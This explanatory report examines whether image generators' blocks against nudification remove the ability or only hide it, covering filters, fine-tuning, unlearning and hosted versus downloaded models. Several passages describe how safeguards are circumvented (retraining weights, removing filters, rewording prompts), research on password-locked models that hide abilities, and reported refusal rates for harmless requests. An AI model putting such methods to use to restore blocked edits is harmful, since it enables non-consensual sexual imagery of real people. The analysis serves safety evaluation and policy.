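# Can a generative AI model lose one ability, or is the ability only blocked?

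## How an image service works and where a block can be placed

Generative AI models learn from existing examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. Image generators make pictures, usually from a written description (the prompt), and many can also alter a photograph that the user uploads. Some people use them for nudification, which means turning a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised one. Companies try to prevent this with blocks, which are any measures meant to stop a service from producing a given kind of output. Sometimes a company announces that its generator can no longer undress people in pictures.

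Such an announcement may mean that engineers changed the model itself, or that the model is unchanged and a separate program now blocks the request. The two look the same to the user. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model makes a picture and what else is between the user and the model.

### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a picture and have a neural network predict the noise they added. They do this for a huge number of pictures and every amount of noise, from a light grain to pure static. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To generate an image, the program starts from static, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats, so that the result looks a little more like a picture after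 each pass.

Running the denoising process on every pixel is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that one earlier model took between 25 and 1,000 passes. They instead compressed the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, ran the whole denoising process on that grid, and expanded the result into pixels once at the end. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works this way. Rombach and colleagues also added a general way to feed in text. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and at each pass "cross-attention" layers in the network calculate how much each word matters to each part of the half-finished picture.

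Pictures follow their prompts more closely with one further step, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the label or caption for a random share of the examples, so that a single network learns to remove noise both with a description and without one. At generation time the program runs the network twice per pass and combines the two predictions:

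e = e(no text) + w × [e(text) − e(no text)]

Here e(no text) is the noise the network predicts when the prompt is empty, which amounts to its guess about pictures in general. The term e(text) is its prediction with the prompt supplied. The bracket is therefore the difference that the words make, and w sets how hard to push in that direction. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary prediction with text. Above 1, as the survey *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the model also moves actively away from the prediction without text. Suppose that at one spot in the grid the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 1 the result is 0.30. At w = 7.5, a setting that Brooks, Holynski and Efros used in *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), it is 0.95. The price of a high w is variety: the pictures look better and match the prompt better, and they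 also look more like one another. (Ho and Salimans write the weight as 1 + w, so their w is one lower than the w above.)

The same arithmetic can steer a picture away from something. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that compute a bracket of this kind for an unwanted concept, such as nudity, and subtract it whenever the picture starts to move toward that concept. These safeguards change only the sampling code, which runs the network's passes, and leave the network itself unchanged.

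Recent models often use a variant called flow matching. Examples include the model described in Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) and FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model from Black Forest Labs. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) blend picture and noise along a straight line and train the network to predict the direction from one end to the other. For placing a block, the outline is the same. The network starts with noise, runs some number of times guided by a prompt, and produces a picture.

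### Editing a photograph

Undressing is an edit of an existing photograph. From text alone, a model usually generates a person who doesn't exist, so a fake of a classmate or a neighbour generally needs a photograph. Public figures are an exception, since according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the model can often depict them from a text prompt.

The simplest way to bring in an existing image is to change the starting point. The initial noise can be random or can come from an input image, and *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) treats this distinction as crucial. If the program adds only part of the usual noise to a photograph and then removes it using a new prompt, the broad layout stays the same and the details change. In another method, inpainting, the user marks a region and the model fills in only that region.

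Brooks and colleagues wanted to do without the marking, and to let people simply write what should change. No large collection of before-and-after pictures with instructions existed, so they manufactured one. They wrote 700 example edits by hand, trained the language model GPT-3 on them to produce many more, and had Stable Diffusion draw the matching pairs of pictures, over 450,000 in all. Then they trained Stable Diffusion further on those pairs, with the original photograph as an extra input. Their guidance formula has two weights:

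e = e(nothing) + w₁ × [e(photo) − e(nothing)] + w₂ × [e(photo and text) − e(photo)]

Raising w₁ keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising w₂ makes it follow the instruction more strongly.

A single network can both generate and edit pictures. Batifol and colleagues trained one to produce a target picture from an instruction and an optional second picture. The network edits the second picture if it is given one and otherwise draws from scratch. The researchers started with a finished text-to-image model and trained it on millions of related picture pairs, so the model could also use what it had learned about drawing for editing.

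An image model that removes someone's clothes in a photograph has to invent the body from what it learned in training, because the camera never recorded it. The photograph supplies the face, pose and room that make the result pass for a real person. Better editing makes these fakes more believable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists more consistent edits among the model's improvements and warns that, without safeguards, its added realism could make sexual deepfakes more convincing.

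### Weights, fine-tuning and add-ons

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and for practical purposes they are the model. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 has about 20 billion weights. Anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the result is a second file as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs far fewer resources. It freezes the original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A table of 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. If B is two columns wide and A is two rows high, the add-on holds only 49,152. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method reduced the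 file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can attach, detach or swap such an add-on without altering the original weights.

A company can fine-tune a model to make it worse at producing nudity, and somebody else can use fine-tuning, or a LoRA, to make it better at this. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) mentions that the sharing sites Hugging Face and CivitAI now moderate LoRAs made to produce non-consensual intimate imagery.

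LoRA came out of work on language models, which also supply much of the evidence on how well blocks hold up. A language model writes text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the program picks one and appends it. Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA mean the same thing as in an image model, but a language model can also decline in words. It produces a refusal the same way it produces any other text, and refusal training (fine-tuning on examples of declined requests) makes refusals more likely after certain prompts. Some image generators share this left-to-right design. OpenAI used it for image generation in GPT-4o, unlike in its earlier DALL·E series. xAI also used it for Aurora, the model behind *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), which predicts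 the next token in a mixed stream of text and image data.

### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model is available only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Black Forest Labs offers both kinds in its FLUX.2 family. Customers send requests to FLUX.2 [pro] on the company's servers, while Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* is a file of 32 billion weights on Hugging Face, with more than 220,000 downloads in one month.

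The first example is a harmless request to a hosted chat service. A woman uploads a holiday photograph of herself and asks the service to make her red raincoat green.

The provider can block a user through account and region rules before checking the content of her request. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its products and puts extra limits on users it believes to be under 18. Providers also release features country by country. xAI first released Aurora in select countries, and Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.6 in the European Union three weeks later than elsewhere. Those were launch schedules, but providers can use the same controls to turn off a feature in one country while the model runs unchanged in others.

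Next, in a chat service, her message reaches a language model that decides whether to call the image generator. OpenAI describes this chat model as the first line of defence. The arrangement goes back at least to DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes how ChatGPT wrote the prompts for a separate image model and could decline to write one.

The prompt filter comes next and checks the request before generation begins. For an edit, the request includes the photograph. Whether an instruction is harmless often depends on who is in the picture, so OpenAI assesses the text and the uploaded image together. When it launched GPT-4o's image generation, the company also ran a classifier that sorted uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, and a realistic child. It refused edits to images in the last group and tuned the classifier to put doubtful cases there, so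 it might have refused even to change the color of a young-looking adult's raincoat.

If the request passes, it reaches the image model, whose weights can contain a block. Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress certain concepts, both when it generates images from text and when it edits uploaded ones. A diffusion model treated this way outputs an image even when it refuses, because it cannot reply in words. When Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to test its models, labellers noted whether a model had ignored the instruction, cropped the image or obscured the offending part.

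Finally, a separate model called an output classifier checks the finished picture and can withhold it. At this stage, OpenAI uses classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a model it trained to reason about its content rules. The picture of the green raincoat passes, so the woman receives it. If she had repeatedly tried to make prohibited images, the provider could also have closed her account.

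*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that current commercial systems from OpenAI and Google combine input classifiers, output moderation and a model trained to avoid prohibited content. It also notes that developers using OpenAI's GPT-Image models can choose between two levels of moderation, the lower one much more permissive. The provider decides which blocks developers can adjust. In the hosted version of FLUX.1 Kontext, developers can adjust the filter for gore but cannot adjust or remove the filters for intimate imagery and child abuse material, according to the model's card in NVIDIA's documentation.

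### The same request on downloaded weights

The woman could instead run FLUX.2 [dev] on her own computer, since a compressed version fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Her raincoat would still turn green, but most of the parts of the service that surrounded the model would be gone or up to her.

| Place for a block | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account and region rules | Provider enforces them | Apply at most to the download, not to later use |
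| Chat model in front | Provider runs it | Absent unless the user adds one |
| Prompt filter | Provider runs it | Separate code; the user decides whether to run it |
| Steering during generation | Provider's sampling code | The user's sampling code |
| Training of the image model | In the weights | Still in the weights, until someone trains them further |
| Output classifier | Provider runs it | Separate code; the user decides whether to run it |
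| Monitoring and bans | Provider can close the account | No account to close |

Law and contract can limit some misuse of a model that people run themselves. Black Forest Labs ships filters with FLUX.2 [dev], and the licence requires users to run them or review the output by hand. The company may make random checks on the deployers it knows about, and it sends takedown requests to websites that misuse its models. But a licence only works on people who intend to follow it, and someone running the model privately for nudification is unlikely to be a known deployer. Black Forest Labs also points out that a developer who discovers a weakness after release cannot withdraw every copy of the model.

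So the only technical block certain to come with the file is what training put into the weights or kept out of them, and anyone who downloads the file can train it again. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power that retraining would take. Its tests with Cinder used close to 4,000 prompts across its own and competitors' models, but did not measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning or LoRAs.

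## What would count as disabling a capability

Whether Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning disables anything depends on how much work it takes to reverse. A few test prompts won't settle it.

### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is what a model or service does in response to ordinary requests. Capability is what a model can produce when someone tries as hard as possible to draw it out, within a stated budget and level of access. The two can differ even when nobody has added a block, because the wording of a prompt affects how well a model performs.

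Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability. For translation from French, it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt would work but the developer doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from the developer.

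This account deliberately covers only what prompts can bring out, and leaves out anything that fine-tuning could bring back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can behave almost identically and still learn the same skill at very different speeds. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern with multiplication and division.

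### A definition by cost

That distance is something researchers can measure. The restoration cost of a blocked behaviour is the least effort, in time, money, queries or training steps, that brings it back. A capability counts as removed, for a person with given access, when restoring it costs about as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. It counts as obscured when restoring it costs far less. As a ratio:

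r = (cost of restoring it in the blocked model) / (cost of teaching it to a comparable model that never had it)

An r near 1 means removed and an r near 0 means obscured. In between, the number is more informative than either word.

Similar measures already exist in research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge or abilities. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes "relearn time", the number of passes through the deleted data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. It also describes an index based on this measure, which is close to 1 when unlearning has worked and far below 1 when information remains. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an adversary "would rather start from scratch".

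Training from scratch is an awkward baseline, though, because by that measure a skill can count as obscured in a model that was never taught it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games but withheld the training signal for replies to check. When they later supplied it, the most advanced of these models learned to answer checks with less than 1% of the data that an untrained network of the same size needed (3.1–7.5% counting the warm-up steps). The fair comparison is with a model that is equally good at everything else. In their tests, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had learned to answer checks and then lost the skill, which puts r for the lost skill between 0.05 and 0.2.

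Whether a skill has been disabled also depends on what counts as bringing it back. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network trained to stop reporting one feature of its input. One simple repair made the network detect the feature again. Another raised the output, but the network then also reported the feature in inputs that didn't contain it, so the repair had not restored the ability. By the same standard, an image editor has not regained nudification if it responds to a request to undress someone with a smear of skin tones.

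A high r does not guarantee safety, because teaching the skill to a new model may also take little training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. Its model consists of a single number, a, and outputs a × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. At a = 0 the capability is gone, because the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. One training step of the right size sets a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A model that had never learned the task would also start at a = 0 and need the same single step, so r is 1.

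For the people a block is meant to protect, the absolute effort matters as well as the ratio. Friction is the effort a block adds for someone who wants the blocked output. It can be much lower than the effort of restoring the ability, because that person may be able to use another model instead. Henderson and colleagues argue that access controls in general lose their effectiveness once an equally capable open model is available. If restoring nudification in one service would take 400 hours but a rival site offers it in ten minutes, the friction is about ten minutes.

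### Three kinds of access

An ordinary user of a hosted service can write prompts, upload pictures and try again. A customer with fine-tuning access can also send the provider training examples. The provider can inspect those examples, test the altered model and keep its filters running around it. Someone who has the weights can do anything with the model their computer and skills allow.

The comparison must assume the same access to both models. An ordinary user can't train a model, so the baseline for them is how hard it would be to use only prompts and uploads to get the picture from a model that was never taught to make it.

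Suppose a company fine-tunes an image editor until it stops undressing people. The company offers the editor as a hosted service, lets business customers fine-tune it, and publishes the weights. The numbers below are invented. They are the hours of skilled work needed for a first convincing result, with computing costs converted into hours.

| Person | Blocked model | Never-taught model | r | Verdict |
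|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 | Removed |
| Customer who may fine-tune | 60 | 200 | 0.3 | Partly obscured |
| Holder of the weights | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | Obscured |

The model and the block are the same in every row, but the claim "Our editor can no longer undress people" is fair for the first row and false for the third.

People can also move between rows. Meta released its Llama language model only to approved applicants, but Henderson and colleagues recount that it leaked online anyway. Only one person has to do the two hours of work in the third row, because if that person shares the altered file, everybody else can download it.

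### Removing information and suppressing output

Discussions of unlearning often use "removal" in another sense, which concerns the training data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Nobody can find one training picture in a model's weights and delete it like a record in a database. The reliable way to remove the picture is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive. They therefore consider most methods called unlearning in generative AI to be suppression. Some alter the trained model to make certain outputs less likely, while others leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. By this definition, refusal training and output classifiers both count as suppression.

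Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. Suppressing an output leaves the data's influence in the weights, and removing that influence may not prevent the unwanted output, because these models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. In their sense, the copyrighted pictures are absent from the model. Judged by the effort needed to get a picture of Mickey, the ability is still there, because a prompt is enough.

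To be sure that a model can't generate Spiderman, a developer might have to give up training data on comic books, spiders and the human form. A filter, by contrast, must learn what Spiderman looks like to block him, so the service as a whole may contain that information even if the generator doesn't. The same is true of a classifier that detects nudity.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", proposes reserving the term for methods whose result approximately matches a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Under that definition, any skill that came from the data has to go too. A method designed to keep the skill may be useful, but the paper classes it as suppression or editing. Checking for a match by comparing outputs alone can be misleading. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a bilingual model matched in its outputs, but the match failed as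 soon as someone trained the model further.

Whether a company owes removal or only suppression depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their photographs in training has a claim to removal, whatever the model produces. The company may have to remove illegal material, such as images of child abuse, from the training data in any case. But a victim of nudification is harmed by the model's output, so suppression would be enough if it held, which the cost test checks.

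### Abilities hidden on purpose

When a little training brings a skill back, the training may have taught the skill afresh. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their experiment so that they would know in advance whether the model still had the skill. They fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without the password.

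They did this for computer programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. When the task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have unblocked an ability the model already had.

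Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and unlocking generally carried over between subjects even when the researchers had locked each with its own password. Training on answers written by a weaker model worked less well. The locked models ended up better than the weaker model, but often well below what they could do with the password. The ability to explain coding errors also never fully returned after training on the reference examples, probably because the models couldn't imitate those examples well.

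The researchers had added these locks by fine-tuning finished models, which may make the locks unusually shallow. So they also trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still not much.

The result describes one simple kind of hiding. The models had just been trained on the strong behaviour, so it may have been easier to reach than an ability that a real model has picked up incidentally. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks hard to break. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later added a training method to make such locks harder to break, and a company that wants to protect its block would presumably try harder too. Still, the experiment shows that a model can perform badly on every ordinary prompt and yet need only one example to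 perform well.

### The argument that blocks only obscure

Results like these encourage a general argument that no block disables anything:

1. The weights still encode the ability.
2. Some input or small change reaches it.
3. Someone will find that input or change.

The first premise is true of every filter, because a filter does not change the weights. It is often true of changes to the weights as well. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports edits that stopped a small language model from producing a memorised secret. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) could still identify the secret perfectly, and after one kind of edit, a single step of training on the secret made the model produce it again. The survey *SoK* (2025) explains that developers accept this because true removal often means changing all the weights, which is hard at scale and can damage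 the rest of the model.

But in an image model, some erasure methods steer the model away from a concept, while others do more damage to the concept itself. The word "encode" is also ambiguous. In Rosati and colleagues' one-number model, the output contains no information about the task, yet one step restores the skill. So the conclusion can hold even when the first premise is false, and it is better to argue about how much work it takes to restore a skill.

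The second premise joins two claims, that a changed input can restore a blocked ability and that a small change to the weights can, and tests support the second better than the first. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, reworded in various ways, to language models treated with one of eight unlearning methods. Guessing would score 25%, and one model scored 66.5% before treatment. With one of the methods, a particular rewording raised the treated model's score from about 30% to 57.3%. No rewording had a comparable effect with the other seven, although four of those had also made the models worse at general knowledge. A determined attacker would adapt rather than use a fixed list of rewordings, as this test did, but the results are still evidence that changing the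 input doesn't always work. A small change to the weights is more dependable. Brief retraining restored the ability in Lee and colleagues' small models treated with RMU, one of the seven methods that withstood rewording. But not every small change works. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fifty steps of training on related text that left out the secret did not bring it back.

The third premise is a prediction about people, and it is safe when many people want the output, can tell at once whether they have it, and can share what they learn. Nudification meets all three conditions. Also, only the first person has to discover the method. Henderson and colleagues cite a Reddit tutorial for removing Stable Diffusion's safety filter, advertised as taking five seconds.

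A company that runs a hosted service has a good reply to both the second and the third premise, because it decides which inputs and changes are possible. Users can't retrain the model because they don't have access to its weights. The company can also limit the number of attempts, fix a weakness once it hears of one, and block inputs that would work on the bare model before they reach it.

This reply has limits. An image editor has to accept photographs of people and instructions in ordinary language, so the company can't restrict the inputs to a short safe list. Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against hoping for a model that does "everything but X". They compare generative AI to a personal computer, which, unlike a toaster, could be used to design a bioweapon because it can do so many things. The company's control also requires constant monitoring, and it ends if the weights leak.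 If the block is a filter, the company can restore the behaviour by switching the filter off, so anyone who relies on the block is relying on the company's future decisions.

The argument is therefore strong against blocks inside downloadable weights, and most of the evidence supports it. It is weaker against a hosted service, because it may show that the ability still exists on the company's servers, but only tests of the whole service can show whether a user can reach it and how much effort that takes.

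### Hard cases

Suppose neither of two people ever speaks Dutch, one because she refuses to, though she speaks it well, and the other because he has forgotten the Dutch he spoke as a child. An apology or a small payment might get her speaking it again within a minute. He would need months of lessons, though probably fewer than a beginner. Judged by the effort needed to restore the ability, her Dutch is plainly obscured. His seems partly obscured too, since something of the language must remain if it comes back faster than he first learned it.

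The comparison with a model is limited. A person who refuses has reasons and may keep refusing whatever they are offered, but a different prompt or more training can overcome a language model's refusal.

Replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers would remove nudification along with every other ability, so the comparison has to be with a model that can still do the rest of its job. The same problem arises to a lesser degree with the four unlearning methods that lowered general knowledge in Jang and colleagues' tests, because some of their resistance to rewording may be an overall loss of ability.

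The most common hard case is when people try to restore a capability and fail. The effort needed to restore it is the least that any possible method would take, including methods nobody has thought of. A successful attempt therefore sets an upper limit on that effort, but all we learn from a failed one is that certain people didn't succeed with a certain budget.

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a forbidden picture, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the probability of 3,000 failures in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A million similar attempts by users would then produce about 1,000 forbidden pictures. This calculation assumes that users' attempts resemble the testers', so it doesn't account for tricks that no tester tried.

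A low test score can also exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost. One of the unlearned models that Jang and colleagues studied scored about 30% overall, close to guessing. But only 40% of its answers were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct. Part of the low score therefore came from the model's failure to name an option.

Password-locked models are a rare case in which researchers can tell that a search for an ability has failed, because they know the ability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no good examples because the model produces answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and seldom produced a correct answer to reward. It failed when the researchers had trained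 the locked model to output random text. An auditor using only reinforcement learning would have found no ability in that last model, even though it could do the task whenever the prompt contained the password.

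## Whether forbidden edits can be separated from permitted ones

When a company says that it has disabled nudification, it usually also means that everything else still works. A block is narrow if it stops the forbidden pictures and leaves the permitted ones alone. It can fail at either half, so it takes two numbers to describe one:

miss rate = forbidden requests that get through / all forbidden requests

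wrong-block rate = permitted requests that the service blocks / all permitted requests

A service can avoid missing any violations by blocking every edit, or avoid turning away honest users by blocking none.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured both errors on image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They collected 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 risk categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as improving the quality, three would reduce the risk by obscuring something, and three asked for something harmful. In the table, the permitted requests are neutral edits of safe pictures and risk-reducing edits of any picture.

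| System | Miss rate | Wrong-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12.9% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen editor, hosted | 92.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen editor, downloaded weights | 100% | 0% |

The models tested date from 2025. The researchers counted whether each model allowed or blocked an edit, not whether the resulting picture was harmful, so some of the "misses" may have produced harmless pictures. The wrong-block rates are also higher than most users would see, because even the safe pictures came from risky categories. On a separate set of ordinary photographs, Gemini's wrong-block rate fell to 3.6%.

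Wrongly blocking even 3.6% of permitted requests produces many errors when most requests are harmless. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which xAI's assistant Grok produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received it. Suppose that 3,000 of every 100,000 requests to a service are forbidden, and that it blocks 87% of these and 3.6% of the rest. It would block 2,610 forbidden requests and 3,492 permitted ones, so more than half of the blocked requests would be permitted ones.

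A block that lets through fewer harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image generators on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts with alarming wording. The generators that handled the harmful prompts more safely also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). This pattern comes from only five older products and doesn't rule out a better block that reduces both errors. Error rates also depend on the service through which a model is used. When used through OpenAI's developer interface, DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy, but it refused 88% when used through ChatGPT.

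### Abilities that nudification shares with ordinary edits

One argument that nudification can't be cleanly separated from permitted edits inside a model is that both rely on the same abilities. To undress someone in a photograph, a model has to draw a body, change the clothes and keep the person recognisable. People use all three abilities for ordinary edits, so a developer can't remove any of them without losing permitted pictures. If the developer leaves all three in place, the model can combine them to undress someone.

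Virtual try-on, which shows a shopper wearing a garment from a catalogue, needs all three abilities. Earlier try-on systems often left traces of the old garment's outline. To avoid this, the system in *Clothing agnostic Pre-inpainting Virtual Try-ON* (2025) erases the outline and fills in arms and skin to suit the person's build before it adds the new garment. Its developers expected this step to help with short-sleeved and sleeveless clothes. The step is much the same operation as undressing someone, over a smaller area. *InstructVVT* (2026), which describes a video try-on system, lists online retail and accessibility among its uses and warns that people could use the same capability to alter someone's appearance without consent.

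Users want image models to be good at combining things. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 image generators on requests whose parts were each harmless but together made a harmful picture. The models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to fail more often.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, studied the same problem by varying the training data. They trained one generator design several times on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce unsafe images. When they removed every training image that one safety classifier had flagged, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered this to 13.6%. Too few unsafe images had slipped past the filters to explain these results, and the researchers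 suspect that the model combined safe parts into unsafe images.

"Unsafe" covered nine categories in that experiment, including weapons and disasters. Nudity and sexual content were the two that depended most on how much unsafe material the model had seen, which Friedrich and colleagues put down to the specific visual knowledge these pictures require. That counts against the argument from shared abilities, at least for full nudity. A model can swap coats without knowing what a naked body looks like, so there is something for a developer to leave out or remove, at some cost to life drawing and medical illustration. (Removing it from a finished model is messier, since existing methods tend to suppress harmless content as well, as *ForceForget* (2026) notes.)

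The argument is much stronger for underwear and swimwear. A shop that sells bikinis wants a model that can edit a customer's photo to show her wearing one, and such a model also has the ability to edit another woman's photo in the same way without her consent.

### Consent is a fact outside the picture

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself to an image-editing service and asks it to replace her dress with a bikini. Her former boyfriend submits the same photograph and text. Her request is harmless and his is abusive, but any rule that uses only the photograph and the text must treat them alike.

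Suppose a share q of the people who send a given photograph and instruction don't have the consent of the person shown. If the service blocks them all, it is wrong in a share 1 − q of cases, and if it allows them all, it is wrong in a share q. Its error rate can't go below the smaller of the two, even with a more accurate classifier, because the input doesn't include whether the person shown consented.

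Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations on X in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok supplied it. Users wrote as though they were the person in the picture in 57 of these, and referred to somebody else in the other 1,469. Taken at face value, this suggests that q is about 0.96 on X, and that blocking all of these requests would have been wrong 57 times, compared with 1,469 times for allowing them. In a clothes shop's own app, where most people presumably upload pictures of themselves, q could be close to zero, so it might be reasonable to allow the same edit there and block it on X.

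Allowing the 57 and blocking the rest would be unreliable, because anyone can write "me". The researchers treat the wording as a rough proxy, since a user who refers to someone else may have that person's permission, and a user who claims to be the person shown may be lying.

Other facts besides consent are also hard to see. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.725 and 0.736 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and edited pictures showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. Agreement fell to 0.441 when two annotators sorted the people shown into roles such as celebrity, content creator and private individual, which matters for any rule that treats public figures differently.

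Software had more trouble. The researchers used an open-weight model from Alibaba to search the 50,000 conversations, and it flagged 2,643 candidates. A human annotator rejected 1,117 of them. That error rate was acceptable for a first pass that a person checked, but a service that blocked every flagged conversation would have been wrong in about 42% of those blocks.

Age is also hard to judge, since some adults look younger than they are. OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs treated doubtful cases as children, so it wrongly blocked more adults but missed fewer children.

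### From a coat to swimwear to nudity

A user could ask a model to edit a photograph of an adult in a winter coat so that the person wears a different coat, swimwear, or nothing. The person may be the user, who consents, or a stranger, who doesn't, or someone a model invented.

Two simple rules forbid different edits. A pixel rule depends only on the finished picture and, in this version, blocks nudity. A consent rule blocks whatever the person shown would object to. It therefore allows any edit to a picture of an invented person, who can't object, and presumably allows giving a stranger a different coat.

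| Edit | The user, who consents | A stranger | An invented adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different coat | Both rules allow | Both rules allow | Both rules allow |
| Swimwear | Both rules allow | Pixel rule allows, consent rule blocks | Both rules allow |
| Nudity | Pixel rule blocks, consent rule allows | Both rules block | Pixel rule blocks, consent rule allows |

The pixel rule allows one violation of consent, the stranger in swimwear, and blocks two nudes that don't violate consent. If the company extends the rule to swimwear, the rule blocks every violation but also wrongly blocks four of the nine combinations, including an invented woman in a swimsuit.

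Many companies don't want to produce nudes of anyone, so they would consider the two blocked nudes policy rather than mistakes. The swimwear row is harder to resolve with a blanket ban, because pictures of people in swimwear are ordinary and the one forbidden combination looks exactly like the permitted ones.

### The hijab and the dress

The top row looks safe only because of the assumption about the coat. Removing a garment such as a hijab can violate someone's wishes without exposing what most rules count as nudity. In *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, published on 1 October 2026, Young (2026) reports that the Guardian gave four assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini first refused, then produced a picture of her without it when the newspaper asked for a more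 "western" look. Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, replied that it wouldn't make the edit even if it could.

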